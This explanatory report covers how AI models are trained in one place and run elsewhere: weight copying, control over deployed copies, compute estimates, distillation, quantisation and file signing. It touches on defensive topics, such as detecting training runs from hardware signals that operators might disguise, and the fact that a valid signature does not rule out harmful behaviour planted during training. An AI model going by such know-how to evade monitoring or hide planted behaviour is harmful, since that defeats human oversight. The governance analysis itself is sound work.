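# Training AI models in one place and running them in another

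## What is separated when a model is trained in one place and run in another

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that calculates with them. The model's developer sets the weights through training, a long computation over a large amount of text, images or sound. The trained weights are stored in a file. Anyone with this file and suitable hardware can run the model on new input to get output, a process called inference, which leaves the weights unchanged.

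A model is trained in one data centre or a few. Inference can happen wherever there is a copy of the weights, such as in the developer's own data centres, on another company's servers, in a ministry's machine room, or on a laptop or phone. Deployment means making a model available for use in any of these places. It can move the weights far from where they were trained, and it can give someone else control over them, but either can happen without the other.

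### From a body of text to an answer in Basel

Apertus is a convenient example because its developers, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), have published nearly every step of how they made it. They released the first version in September 2025 and version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, each in two sizes of about 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

The developers began by assembling 15 trillion tokens of text for the first version (a token is a word or a piece of one), in more than 1,000 languages. They left out websites whose owners had opted out, and they removed personal information. They then converted the text into long sequences of whole numbers, one per token. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that the result took up about 63 terabytes, in some 2,800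 files.

Training ran on Alps, the supercomputer that CSCS operates in Lugano. Most language models are trained in broadly the same way. The software feeds in a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. It then adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct token more probable, and moves on to the next batch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by over 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in the model's network, and training as the adjustment of those strengths. Training the larger Apertus model took roughly three months and used up to 4,096 chips at a time.

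This long first stage, pre-training, yields a model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Later stages change the weights again. In fine-tuning, the developers train the model on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations for it to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to problems, and the software scores them and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage involves a lot of inference, but it counts as training because the weights change. For version 1.5, the engineers had to keep sending updated weights from the chips that adjusted them to the chips that generated the answers.

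Training can also start from an existing model. For version 1.5, the developers loaded the finished weights of the first version and trained them on 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion more for the large one. This added the ability to take in images and sound. Anyone who has a file of finished weights can use it as a starting point for more training.

During training, the computer regularly saves its state in a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A full checkpoint of the 70-billion-weight model takes up about 1.2 terabytes. About 90 per cent of that is a record of past adjustments, which the training software needs to resume smoothly but which nobody needs to use the model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that stripping out this record leaves 132 gigabytes. These are the weights, at about two bytes each. The terabytes of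 training text stay behind, except for any passages the model has memorised, and the developers used a training method meant to keep those few.

The developers then put the file on Hugging Face, a website where organisations publish models, and anyone who accepts the acceptable-use policy there can download it. Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, uses the first version. According to CSCS (2026), Bajour runs the model locally in its newsroom to help prepare a daily newsletter and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. When a journalist types a question, the machine running the model turns the words into tokens and passes the corresponding numbers through the network's layers, multiplying them by the weights. The result is a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete, without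 changing the weights.

A model's output depends on its configuration as well as its weights. Before releasing version 1.5, the developers gave early copies to 15 outside organisations to test. One of them, OnPrem.ai, found that the large model sometimes kept generating text after finishing a request to an external tool, and made up the tool's reply. The cause was a faulty configuration file. Two hosts with identical weights can therefore offer noticeably different services.

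### Why the two stages can come apart

Copying the weights takes very little work compared with producing them. At one gigabit per second, a good office connection, 132 gigabytes take about 18 minutes to transfer. The copy is as capable as the original, which is unchanged, and further copies are just as easy to make. Running a copy, however, requires chips with enough memory to hold the weights, and every answer uses computing power. Quantisation, which stores many of the weights with fewer bits, reduces the memory needed. OnPrem.ai used it to shrink the 70-billion-weight model to 49 gibibytes (about 53 gigabytes), small enough to run on a single high-end chip. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a practical guide from a Swiss digital agency, mentions people running the small model on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

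A copy also runs without any contact with the place that trained it. The calculation needs the weights, the software and the user's input, all of which can be on one machine. Liip recommends that users download the weights if they want to work offline or "air-gapped", meaning on a machine with no network connection. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of locally run models, treats offline operation as the main reason they are harder to regulate than models in data centres. A developer can write software that won't start until it has contacted a server, but running the weights doesn't require that check.

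A correction made at the training site therefore does not reach copies already distributed. For example, the Hugging Face page for the first large Apertus model, *Apertus 70B 2509*, describes a planned filter to remove personal data from the model's output, because the developers expected people to request such removals. For copies already in circulation, the developers could only ask users to check the page regularly for the filter. With version 1.5, they record who downloads the weights and can send those people updates. This makes a correction more likely to arrive, but the recipient still decides whether to install it.

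Training a model in one place and running it in another is different from spreading one training run over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls the latter distributed training when a central organisation coordinates it. The sites in such a run work on the same unfinished weights and must keep exchanging updates, whereas a copy sent out for inference is finished and needs nothing more from the other copies.

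### Four locations

Describing a model as "Swiss" or "hosted in Europe" may refer to any of four places: where it was trained, where its weights are stored, where inference runs, and where its developer has its headquarters. Apertus was trained in Lugano, and the universities that lead the project are in Zurich and Lausanne. Its weights are on Hugging Face's servers and on the disks of everyone who has downloaded them. Inference runs in Basel, among other places.

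A chip needs a model's weights in its memory to run the model, so the weights are present wherever inference happens, even if only while the machine is on. A hosted service that starts running a model in a new country therefore puts a copy of the weights there, even if its customers never see them. Weights can also be stored where no inference happens, as in a repository or backup that may hold them for years without running them.

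A provider can store its customers' conversations in a different place from where it trains or runs the model. OpenAI has separate settings for storage and processing, neither of which gives the customer the model's weights. Data residency sets where conversations are stored and offers ten regions, while inference residency sets where the chips process a request and offers only three. OpenAI announced in a January 2026 update to *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) that eligible customers could keep inference within the United States or Europe, and tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports the United Arab Emirates as the third region. A company in Japan can therefore have its conversations stored there without a guarantee that the model will process them there.

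### Five arrangements

The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* divides models into two kinds. A closed model runs only on the provider's servers, and customers reach it through an account. An open-weight model can be downloaded by anyone and run on their own hardware. The division is a useful start, but it omits weights that sit on a customer's machine and that the customer isn't free to copy. The table adds two such arrangements and separates hosting near the user from hosting at the developer's main sites.

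| Arrangement | Where inference runs | Who holds the weights | Who can copy or alter them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central hosting | The developer's main data centres | The developer | The developer |
| Hosting by the developer in the user's region | Servers the developer controls, in or near the user's country | The developer | The developer |
| Sealed deployment on the recipient's premises | A machine in the recipient's building | The recipient has the machine; a lock protects the weights on it | The developer, if the lock holds and the recipient lets updates in |
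| Vendor-managed model on a personal device | The user's phone or laptop | The user has the device; the vendor's software manages the file | Mainly the vendor, through updates; a skilled owner may manage to extract the file |
| Open weights | Anywhere with enough memory and computing power | Everyone who has downloaded a copy | Each holder, for that holder's own copy |

In the two middle arrangements, the party that holds the weights does not fully control them. A hospital with a sealed machine in its basement can switch the machine off, but the seal keeps the weights secret and unaltered, so the hospital cannot move them to another supplier's hardware or train them further. The developer may also lose some control. If the machine has no outside connection, the developer cannot monitor how the hospital uses it or replace a faulty version without the hospital's help.

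A deployment on the recipient's premises may or may not be sealed, and the server looks the same from the outside either way. Palantir, a software company that works for governments, has announced a product with the chip maker Nvidia for running Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models inside US agencies. According to the Atlantic Council, the agencies own the resulting weights.

On personal devices, the vendor that supplies a model is often not the developer that trained it. Microsoft's Foundry Local lets software companies ship a model inside an application, and its catalogue includes small versions of Chinese, French and American models. The application's maker decides which version its users get. But if the weights are open, users can download another copy and run it separately, so the vendor controls only the model inside its application.

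Apertus 1.5 is available through an inference service at CSCS, through the Swiss company Infomaniak, and through Public AI's chat site. Public AI (2026) describes itself as the model's official international deployer in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*. Each host can close a user's account or log what the user types, but none can keep the user from the model, because the user can download the weights. When a model is available under several arrangements, the most permissive one determines who controls the weights.

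*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats access as a spectrum, and draws its critical line where weights become publicly available. That seems the right place for misuse by strangers. The line is less helpful for a sealed machine, where much depends on how well the machine is secured and who has the time and motive to break into it.

### Distance and control

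Control over weights means the practical power to decide who may use them, whether anyone may copy or change them, and when to withdraw them. A developer that hosts its own model can update its safety filters, monitor use, cut off a customer or shut down the service. Whether the developer still controls a given copy depends on whether it can still do these things to that copy, not on how far away the copy is.

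Suppose a developer in California installs its model on its own servers in Frankfurt, some 9,000 kilometres away. German customers' questions no longer cross the Atlantic, and answers may arrive a little sooner. In every other technical respect the service is unchanged. Engineers in California can still read the logs, install a new version overnight or erase the Frankfurt copy, and customers still receive only text, with no access to the weights or control over them. The move does put the disks within reach of German courts and gives thieves another site to target. If the developer instead rents the servers from a cloud company, that company physically controls the machines, and the developer must rely on contracts and encryption as well as its own passwords.

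A model can also run close to where it was trained, as Apertus does in Switzerland. It was trained in Lugano, in the canton of Ticino, and the cantonal administration uses it for an in-house translation service so that it can translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider. Having trained the model gives the supercomputing centre in Lugano no technical means to read those documents, suspend the service or stop the canton from retraining its copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers who release weights openly can no longer observe or trace what people do with them, and this is true at any distance. The developers of Apertus gave up control when they published the weights, before anybody in Ticino had installed them.

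Even the Apertus developers can only test other people's copies of their model from the outside. In September 2026 they timed the large model at five outside hosts and on their own servers by sending requests over the network, as a customer would. The average delay ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 seconds. They also wanted to compare the quality of the answers but could not do so properly because several hosts did not offer the kind of connection that most of their tests require, and rate limits slowed the rest.

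DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers its models both through its own app and as downloadable weights. The app sends what users type to servers in China. For this reason, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek in 2025 to stop handling the data of users in Italy. Australia banned the app on government devices, as did a number of agencies in the United States. The same year, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded DeepSeek's weights and tested them on its own servers. It found security weaknesses and built-in censorship, which remain wherever the weights are run, whereas the transfer of data to China is part of the hosted service.

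Moving weights is also easier to reverse than giving up control. The Californian company can remove its model from Frankfurt by deleting a file. A developer that has published its weights can take down the download page, but copies will remain on other people's disks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with closed models, which a developer can patch or pull from distribution after finding a hazard.

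## How much computing power training and inference need

Training and inference need very different amounts of computing power. The common unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. As a good first estimate, training a language model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and inference takes about 2N FLOP for every token the model reads or writes.

### Where the two formulas come from

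To process one token, a machine multiplies each weight by an input number and adds the result to a running total. These two operations per weight add up to 2N FLOP for a model with N weights. Training starts with the same calculation, then the software works backwards through the network to find out how much each weight contributed to the error in the prediction. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, explains that this backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because the software has to compute corrections for both the weights and the inputs to each layer. Training therefore takes six FLOP per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

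The usual formulas for both estimates come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They leave out part of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. That part was small for the short texts used in 2020, but it grows with the length of the text, so the formulas underestimate the computation needed for a request that includes a very long document.

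The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, so 6ND comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Writing a 500-token answer takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, so training used as much arithmetic as writing 90 billion such answers.

Inference has used as much computing power as training when 2N × T = 6ND, where T is the number of tokens that all copies of a model have processed between them. N cancels out, which leaves T = 3D. For Apertus, that is 45 trillion tokens. A single user receiving 50 tokens a second nonstop would need about 28,500 years to reach that total. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, a service would reach 45 trillion tokens in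 15 months, and demand has grown a great deal since Altman's statement.

### Thousands of chips or one

Developers train on thousands of chips mainly because one chip would take centuries. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, can perform up to 989 trillion FLOP a second at the precision most developers train in. It rarely gets near that, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that developers achieve 15 to 35 per cent of the peak in pre-training. At 30 per cent, one H100 would need about 670 years to train the larger Apertus model. With 4,096 H100s, the same work would take two months, not far from the three months that the run on Alps lasted.

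Memory is another reason. It would take 15 H100s merely to hold that model's 1.2-terabyte checkpoint.

The chips also have to be tightly linked. Each one processes its own share of a batch of text and works out corrections to the weights. The chips must combine these corrections before starting the next batch, so that they all use the same updated weights. This happens many thousands of times in a run, and a slow connection to one chip delays all the others. Training therefore produces a distinctive pattern of heavy, steady power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software using such signals has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

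Inference has no such requirement, because one user's question doesn't depend on another's. Each copy of the model needs enough memory for its weights and its working data, which are mostly intermediate results for each token of the conversation so far. The software keeps these results to avoid recomputing them for every new token. A model too large for one chip can be spread over several. For example, Apertus at its full 132 gigabytes fits on two H100s.

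### Total and active weights

Apertus is a dense model, which means every weight takes part in processing every token. Many newer models are mixture-of-experts models, in which most weights belong to separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. All the experts still have to be in memory, because the router may pick different ones for the next token, so the total number of weights determines how much memory a copy needs. The number of active weights, those that process a given token, determines the FLOP. It is the N to use in both formulas, so the break-even point stays at 3D.

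*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, lists figures for several models on a single H100. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has about 30 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up about 62 gigabytes, compared with 28 gigabytes for a dense model with 14 billion weights. With both models stored at 8 bits per weight, Qwen3-30B-A3B generates about 155 tokens a second and the dense model 97. A dense model with 32 billion weights generates 46. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a little over three times as fast as the 32-billion-weight model, which has more than ten times as many active weights, so the FLOP count alone is a poor guide to speed.

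### A worked example: gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Each layer of the model contains 128 experts, and the router picks four per token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has 116.8 billion weights, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. Processing a token therefore takes about 10 billion FLOP, compared with 234 billion for a dense model of the same size.

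OpenAI puts the training run at 2.1 million H100-hours, which is 240 years on one chip or 88 days on a thousand. At the utilisation Denain and Wu assume, that is 1.1 to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which by the 6ND formula corresponds to 36 to 85 trillion training tokens. OpenAI has disclosed only that it trained the model on "trillions of tokens", so nobody outside the company can check this estimate. I think the upper end is probably too high for a model of this size. If so, the simplest explanation would be that the chips were less busy than assumed.

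The claim that the model fits on one 80-gigabyte chip is easier to check. OpenAI stores the experts' weights at 4.25 bits each, which reduces the file to 60.8 gibibytes, or about 65 gigabytes. The published architecture implies that each token in a conversation needs about 37 kilobytes of working data at 16-bit precision, so a conversation at the model's limit of 131,072 tokens needs about 4.8 gigabytes. One 80-gigabyte H100 can therefore hold the model and two or three conversations of that length, or many short ones. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) reports memory use of around 80 gigabytes in practice and a speed of 128 tokens a second on H100s. The paper wrongly gives the number of active experts as eight instead of four, which is some reason for caution about its measurements.

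At 128 tokens a second, the chip performs about 1.3 trillion FLOP a second, roughly a thousandth of its peak. The bottleneck is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data from its memory. The chip has to read all the active weights for every token, so its speed for a single user cannot exceed the bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token. For gpt-oss-120b, it reads about 5 gigabytes per token, of which the active experts make up about 1.9 and the other active weights about 3.1. The second figure assumes that OpenAI left those other weights at 16 bits, as the file size implies.

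A laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 250 gigabytes a second could thus produce at most 50 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. At 100 gigabytes a second, the limit would be 20. Real speeds are lower. For example, an H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, which puts its limit at 670 tokens a second, five times the measured speed. Apertus has fewer weights in total but would run much more slowly on the 96-gigabyte laptop, because the laptop would have to read all of them for every token. Even with the weights compressed to 53 gigabytes, it could not exceed 5 tokens a second.

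A data centre gets more work from each chip by answering many users at once. The chip reads a weight from memory once and applies it to a token from each conversation, so the arithmetic units do more work per read. A laptop with one user can't do this, and most of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

Developers who start from existing weights need far less training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the computing time used to make a recent model for Indian languages, which its developers built by training an earlier model further. The stages took about 53,000 chip-hours in total on Nvidia's H200s, a fortieth of the figure for gpt-oss-120b. At that rate, 500 chips could do the work in four and a half days. Reinforcement learning took only 763 of the chip-hours. The total excludes tests, failed attempts and discarded runs.

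### How developers divide their computing power

Omissions of this kind are large at the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu attribute only 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion to the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. They put the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher because experiments leave chips idle more often.

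The balance between research and inference varies more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 split as roughly even. Epoch AI derives its 2025 figures for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, from press reports of the company's projections. The firmest numbers come from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which Tom's Hardware analyses in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

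| Company and period | Research and training | Serving users | Serving as a share of the two | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users | At most 34% | Tom's Hardware |
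| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | Epoch AI |

The OpenAI figures understate how much inference its models do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing power used when cloud partners such as Microsoft sold access to its models, so its accounts leave out this inference.

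Much of what companies book as research is also technically inference. This includes much of reinforcement learning and, at Anthropic, running Claude for the company's own staff. Researchers also increasingly have models write their code. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. The table is therefore a more reliable guide to who benefits from the computing power than to what the chips are calculating.

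Both uses are growing fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. Anthropic says that customers want more than it can supply, so the low share it devotes to serving customers partly reflects a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens across the industry seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

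Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent. Other organisations therefore use much of the world's AI hardware, and some of it could run copies of models they didn't train.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

Once a training run ends, the developer can use the same chips for inference. The chips' memory limits how many copies of a model they can hold. The 4,096 chips used to train Apertus could hold about 2,000 copies of the model at full size if each chip had 80 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s over 90 to 165 days. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's size, but the cluster could hold 40,000 to 100,000 copies of gpt-oss-120b, one per chip.

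By these formulas, a cluster that trained a model on D tokens can run copies of it that together process 3D tokens in the same time, provided it keeps its chips equally busy. For Apertus, that is 45 trillion tokens in three months, or 5.8 million a second, enough for 116,000 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. Inference usually keeps chips less busy than training does. At a third of the utilisation, the cluster could run just under 40,000 conversations.

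### Trading one stage for the other

A developer with spare chips can run more copies of its model or train a better one that needs less inference for the same work. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that has used 10²⁶ FLOP for training and another 10²⁶ FLOP for inference. Doubling the inference compute would double the output, and within a limited range, doubling the training compute instead can have the same effect for the same total compute.

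Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI, measured how far computing power for training and inference can be traded against each other using several techniques. The simplest is to train a smaller model on more text. A model's prediction error falls as the number of weights or training tokens grows, so extra text can make up for having fewer weights. Using a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to experiments in 2022, Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that a developer could cut the computing power needed for inference to about a fifth by using about 16 times as much for training. Beyond that, shrinking the model raises its error by more than additional text can lower it.

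That trade reduces the total computing power needed for a model with many users. Epoch AI's later analysis gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of computing power for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training cuts inference to a tenth, the total falls from 101 units to 20. In general, if a developer can multiply its training by 10^β to divide its inference by 10^α, its total is lowest when training takes up a share of α/(α + β), which is half when the exponents are equal. Even when the exponents are fairly unequal, the two stages stay within a factor of ten of each other, so Epoch AI expected developers to use similar amounts of computing power for both.

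OpenAI's even split in 2025 fits this prediction, and Anthropic's two-to-one split in favour of research is fairly close. But the argument is about training the model that users receive, and most research spending goes to other work. In 2024, OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on inference as on final training runs. The argument also assumes that a developer can predict demand, which is hard when its revenue grows fourteenfold in a year, as Anthropic's did.

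There is better evidence that developers have reduced the computing power needed to run their models. Villalobos and Atkinson observed in 2023 that the FLOP for a single inference were usually close to the square root of the FLOP for training. This rule gives an inference figure 18 times too high for Apertus and at least 100 times too high for gpt-oss-120b. Long training and mixture-of-experts designs have both widened the gap between training and inference FLOP. They also make it easier to run a model far from the data centre where it was trained, since smaller models need less memory and those with few active weights run faster.

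Extra inference can also make up for less training. Villalobos and Atkinson found that this tradeoff has the widest range in tasks where a computer can check answers with little effort, such as programming problems with automatic tests. A model can make many attempts at these tasks and keep one that passes, so up to a million times more inference can replace a thousandfold increase in training. Where checking takes a lot of effort, they put the limit at about 28 times more inference for a tenfold reduction in training. They had no measurements for chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

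Developers have since trained models specifically to reason in this way. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces OpenAI's charts for o1, an early reasoning model from 2024. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the computing power for either training or inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compares reasoning models on a test of graduate-level science questions. To answer 70 per cent correctly, models with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many. That is within the range of 10 to 100 times that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated. The increase in FLOP is probably smaller, because models with less training tend to have fewer weights and so use fewer FLOP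 per token.

OpenAI's results for gpt-oss show where longer reasoning helps. Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, scores 37.1 per cent at low effort and 91.7 per cent at high effort. The larger model scores 50.4 and 92.5 per cent, so the difference between them nearly disappears at high effort. On the science questions, a larger gap remains at high effort, with the smaller model scoring 71.5 per cent and the larger 80.1. OpenAI attributes such gaps to the smaller model's size, which matters more for tasks that depend on knowledge. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that the weights don't contain, although a search tool may.

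Longer reasoning also shifts some of the computing needed for a given capability from the developer to whoever runs the model. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effect on regulation depends on whether the extra inference serves outside users or further training inside the company. For recipients who run a model on their own machines, longer reasoning mostly means longer waits. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on computers with 16 gigabytes of memory and writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average. A laptop with a memory bandwidth of 100 gigabytes a second can run this model at no more than about 27 tokens a second, so the average problem would take over 12 minutes.

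## How a model gets from the training site to devices and local servers

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, which take up 140 gigabytes and cannot fit in the memory of a phone with 8 gigabytes. The version of a model that reaches a device therefore usually differs from the one that came out of training. The developer picks or makes a version for the target hardware, compresses it, packages and signs the files, and sends them out. The receiving machine checks the files and loads the weights into memory. The model may later be replaced with a new version or removed.

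### Choosing or distilling a version

The target machine's memory limits the size of the model it can run. According to the Atlantic Council, more than thirty kinds of laptop due in autumn 2026 will use an Nvidia chip with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with about 120 billion weights. The largest open-weight models need over a terabyte even after compression, so personal devices run smaller models derived from them.

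One way to make a smaller model is distillation, which trains a "student" on the output of a larger "teacher". The developer collects prompts like those the student will get in use. In the simplest version, the teacher answers each prompt, the developer discards the bad answers, and the student trains on the rest as it would on any other text. This version requires nothing from the teacher except its answers.

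A developer that has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher computes for each next token, which give the student more information per token than ordinary text does. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 per cent and Melbourne 1 per cent. An ordinary training text gives only "Canberra" as the next word. A student that learns to match the teacher's probabilities also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne, and that both are far more plausible than "banana".

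A student model trained only on the teacher's text may do badly when it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers during training. The teacher computes the probabilities it would have assigned at each step of those answers, and the software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

A student model can be much smaller than its teacher. *Muted Distillation* (2026) trains students with 9 billion and 27 billion weights from a teacher with 397 billion, of which 17 billion are active for each token. At 4 bits per weight, the smaller student takes up 4.5 gigabytes and the teacher about 200. But the student still needs about half as much arithmetic per token as the teacher, because it uses 9 billion weights and the teacher uses 17 billion.

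By the formulas in the previous section, the teacher needs 34 billion FLOP to score each token, and training the 9-billion-weight student on that token takes another 54 billion. A billion tokens would take about three and a half days on one H100 at 30 per cent utilisation, though the work would have to be split across several chips because the teacher needs more memory than one has. Many organisations that could never train the teacher can afford this, which makes it harder to limit who can make capable models.

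### Quantisation

Developers usually train with weights of 16 bits or more. Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of values, so that it takes fewer bits to store. For example, to store the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and −0.48 at 4 bits, the software can divide the largest by 7 to get a scale of 0.1. It then divides every weight by this scale and stores the nearest whole number. To use a weight, the chip multiplies the stored number by the scale.

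| Original weight | Number stored at 4 bits | Value used at 4 bits | Value used at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.23 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| −0.48 | −5 | −0.50 | −0.70 |

Two bits allow only four values, here −0.70, −0.23, 0.23 and 0.70. If the inputs to the four weights are 1, 2, 3 and 1, the original weights give a total of −0.08, the 4-bit weights give −0.10, and the 2-bit weights give 0.23, which has the wrong sign. A real model adds up thousands of such products at a time, and many of the errors cancel out, but at 2 bits the errors are large enough that simple rounding tends to seriously degrade the model's output.

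The software gives each small group of weights its own scale, so that one unusually large weight doesn't make all the others less precise. In MXFP4, a common 4-bit format, 32 weights share an 8-bit scale. The scale adds a quarter of a bit per weight, which is where the 4.25 bits in the gpt-oss models come from.

Developers can reduce the damage from rounding by preparing the model for it during training. In quantisation-aware training, the software computes the model's output with rounded weights but applies the corrections to a more precise copy. Over time the weights settle at values that work well after rounding. The *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025) describes a model with about 3 billion weights that Apple trained this way for 2-bit storage. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes the same method at 4 bits for a model nearly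 a thousand times larger. Moonshot began using it at the fine-tuning stage, after pre-training.

### How much quality quantisation costs

The loss depends heavily on which weights the software rounds. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) tests 4-bit formats on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion weights. With all the main layers at about 4 bits, two variants of MXFP4 raised the paper's error measure by 9.6 and 11.8 per cent. With only the experts at 4 bits, the same variants changed it by +0.2 and −0.9 per cent. Judging by the model's published dimensions, the experts hold more than 95 per cent of the weights, so a developer can leave the rest at higher precision and still get most of the reduction in size.

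Kimi K3 follows this pattern, with experts at 4 bits and attention weights at 16. Nvidia (2026) converted the experts to its own 4-bit format and the attention weights to 8 bits, then ran the original and converted versions through six tests. Three scores rose and three fell, none by more than 0.8 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the score fell by 0.4 points, which is less than one question. These results are good evidence that the conversion did little harm. They don't measure the loss from 16 bits to 4, because the experts in the original were already at 4 bits.

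The test set-up mattered much more than the conversion. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming work, Nvidia measured 80.3 per cent for the original Kimi K3 and 80.2 for its converted copy. Moonshot reports 88.3 per cent for the original, using its own software for letting the model operate a computer. If a downloaded model performs worse than advertised, the recipient's software and settings are therefore worth checking before blaming quantisation.

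Developers' claims about compression are harder to check. On the page for an earlier model, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI calls the 4-bit version "lossless", but outsiders would need a 16-bit version of the same model to test that. Apple says its 2026 models keep "high accuracy" after compression, but its published results compare them with the previous year's models, so other improvements made during the year could hide any loss from compression.

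### Packaging, hashes and signatures

A released model is a folder containing the weights, split into many files, along with a configuration file, a table that converts text into tokens, and sometimes program code. Many developers store the weights in the safetensors format, which holds only numbers and their labels. Files in some older formats could also run a hidden program when opened. Nvidia's instructions for Kimi K3 use safetensors, but they also have the user download a software patch and set the server to trust code that comes with the model. That code could still be harmful, because safetensors only makes the weight files safe to open.

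The recipient can check that a file has arrived intact by computing its hash and comparing it with the one the developer published. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so if the two hashes match, the files are the same.

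Checking a file against its published hash only helps if the hash is genuine, and someone who breaks into the download site could replace both. A digital signature addresses this problem. The developer computes the signature from the file's hash and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. The recipient still needs to get the public key from a trustworthy source, and the developer needs to keep the secret key safe.

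A signature doesn't show that the model behaves well. If someone planted a harmful behaviour during training, or the developer made a mistake in the configuration file, the signature will still be valid because the recipient has an exact copy of the signed files. An old version with a known defect also keeps its valid signature, so the recipient has to find out separately which version is current. The signature also doesn't show which file a distant server is running. The server's chip has to provide separate evidence of that, called attestation.

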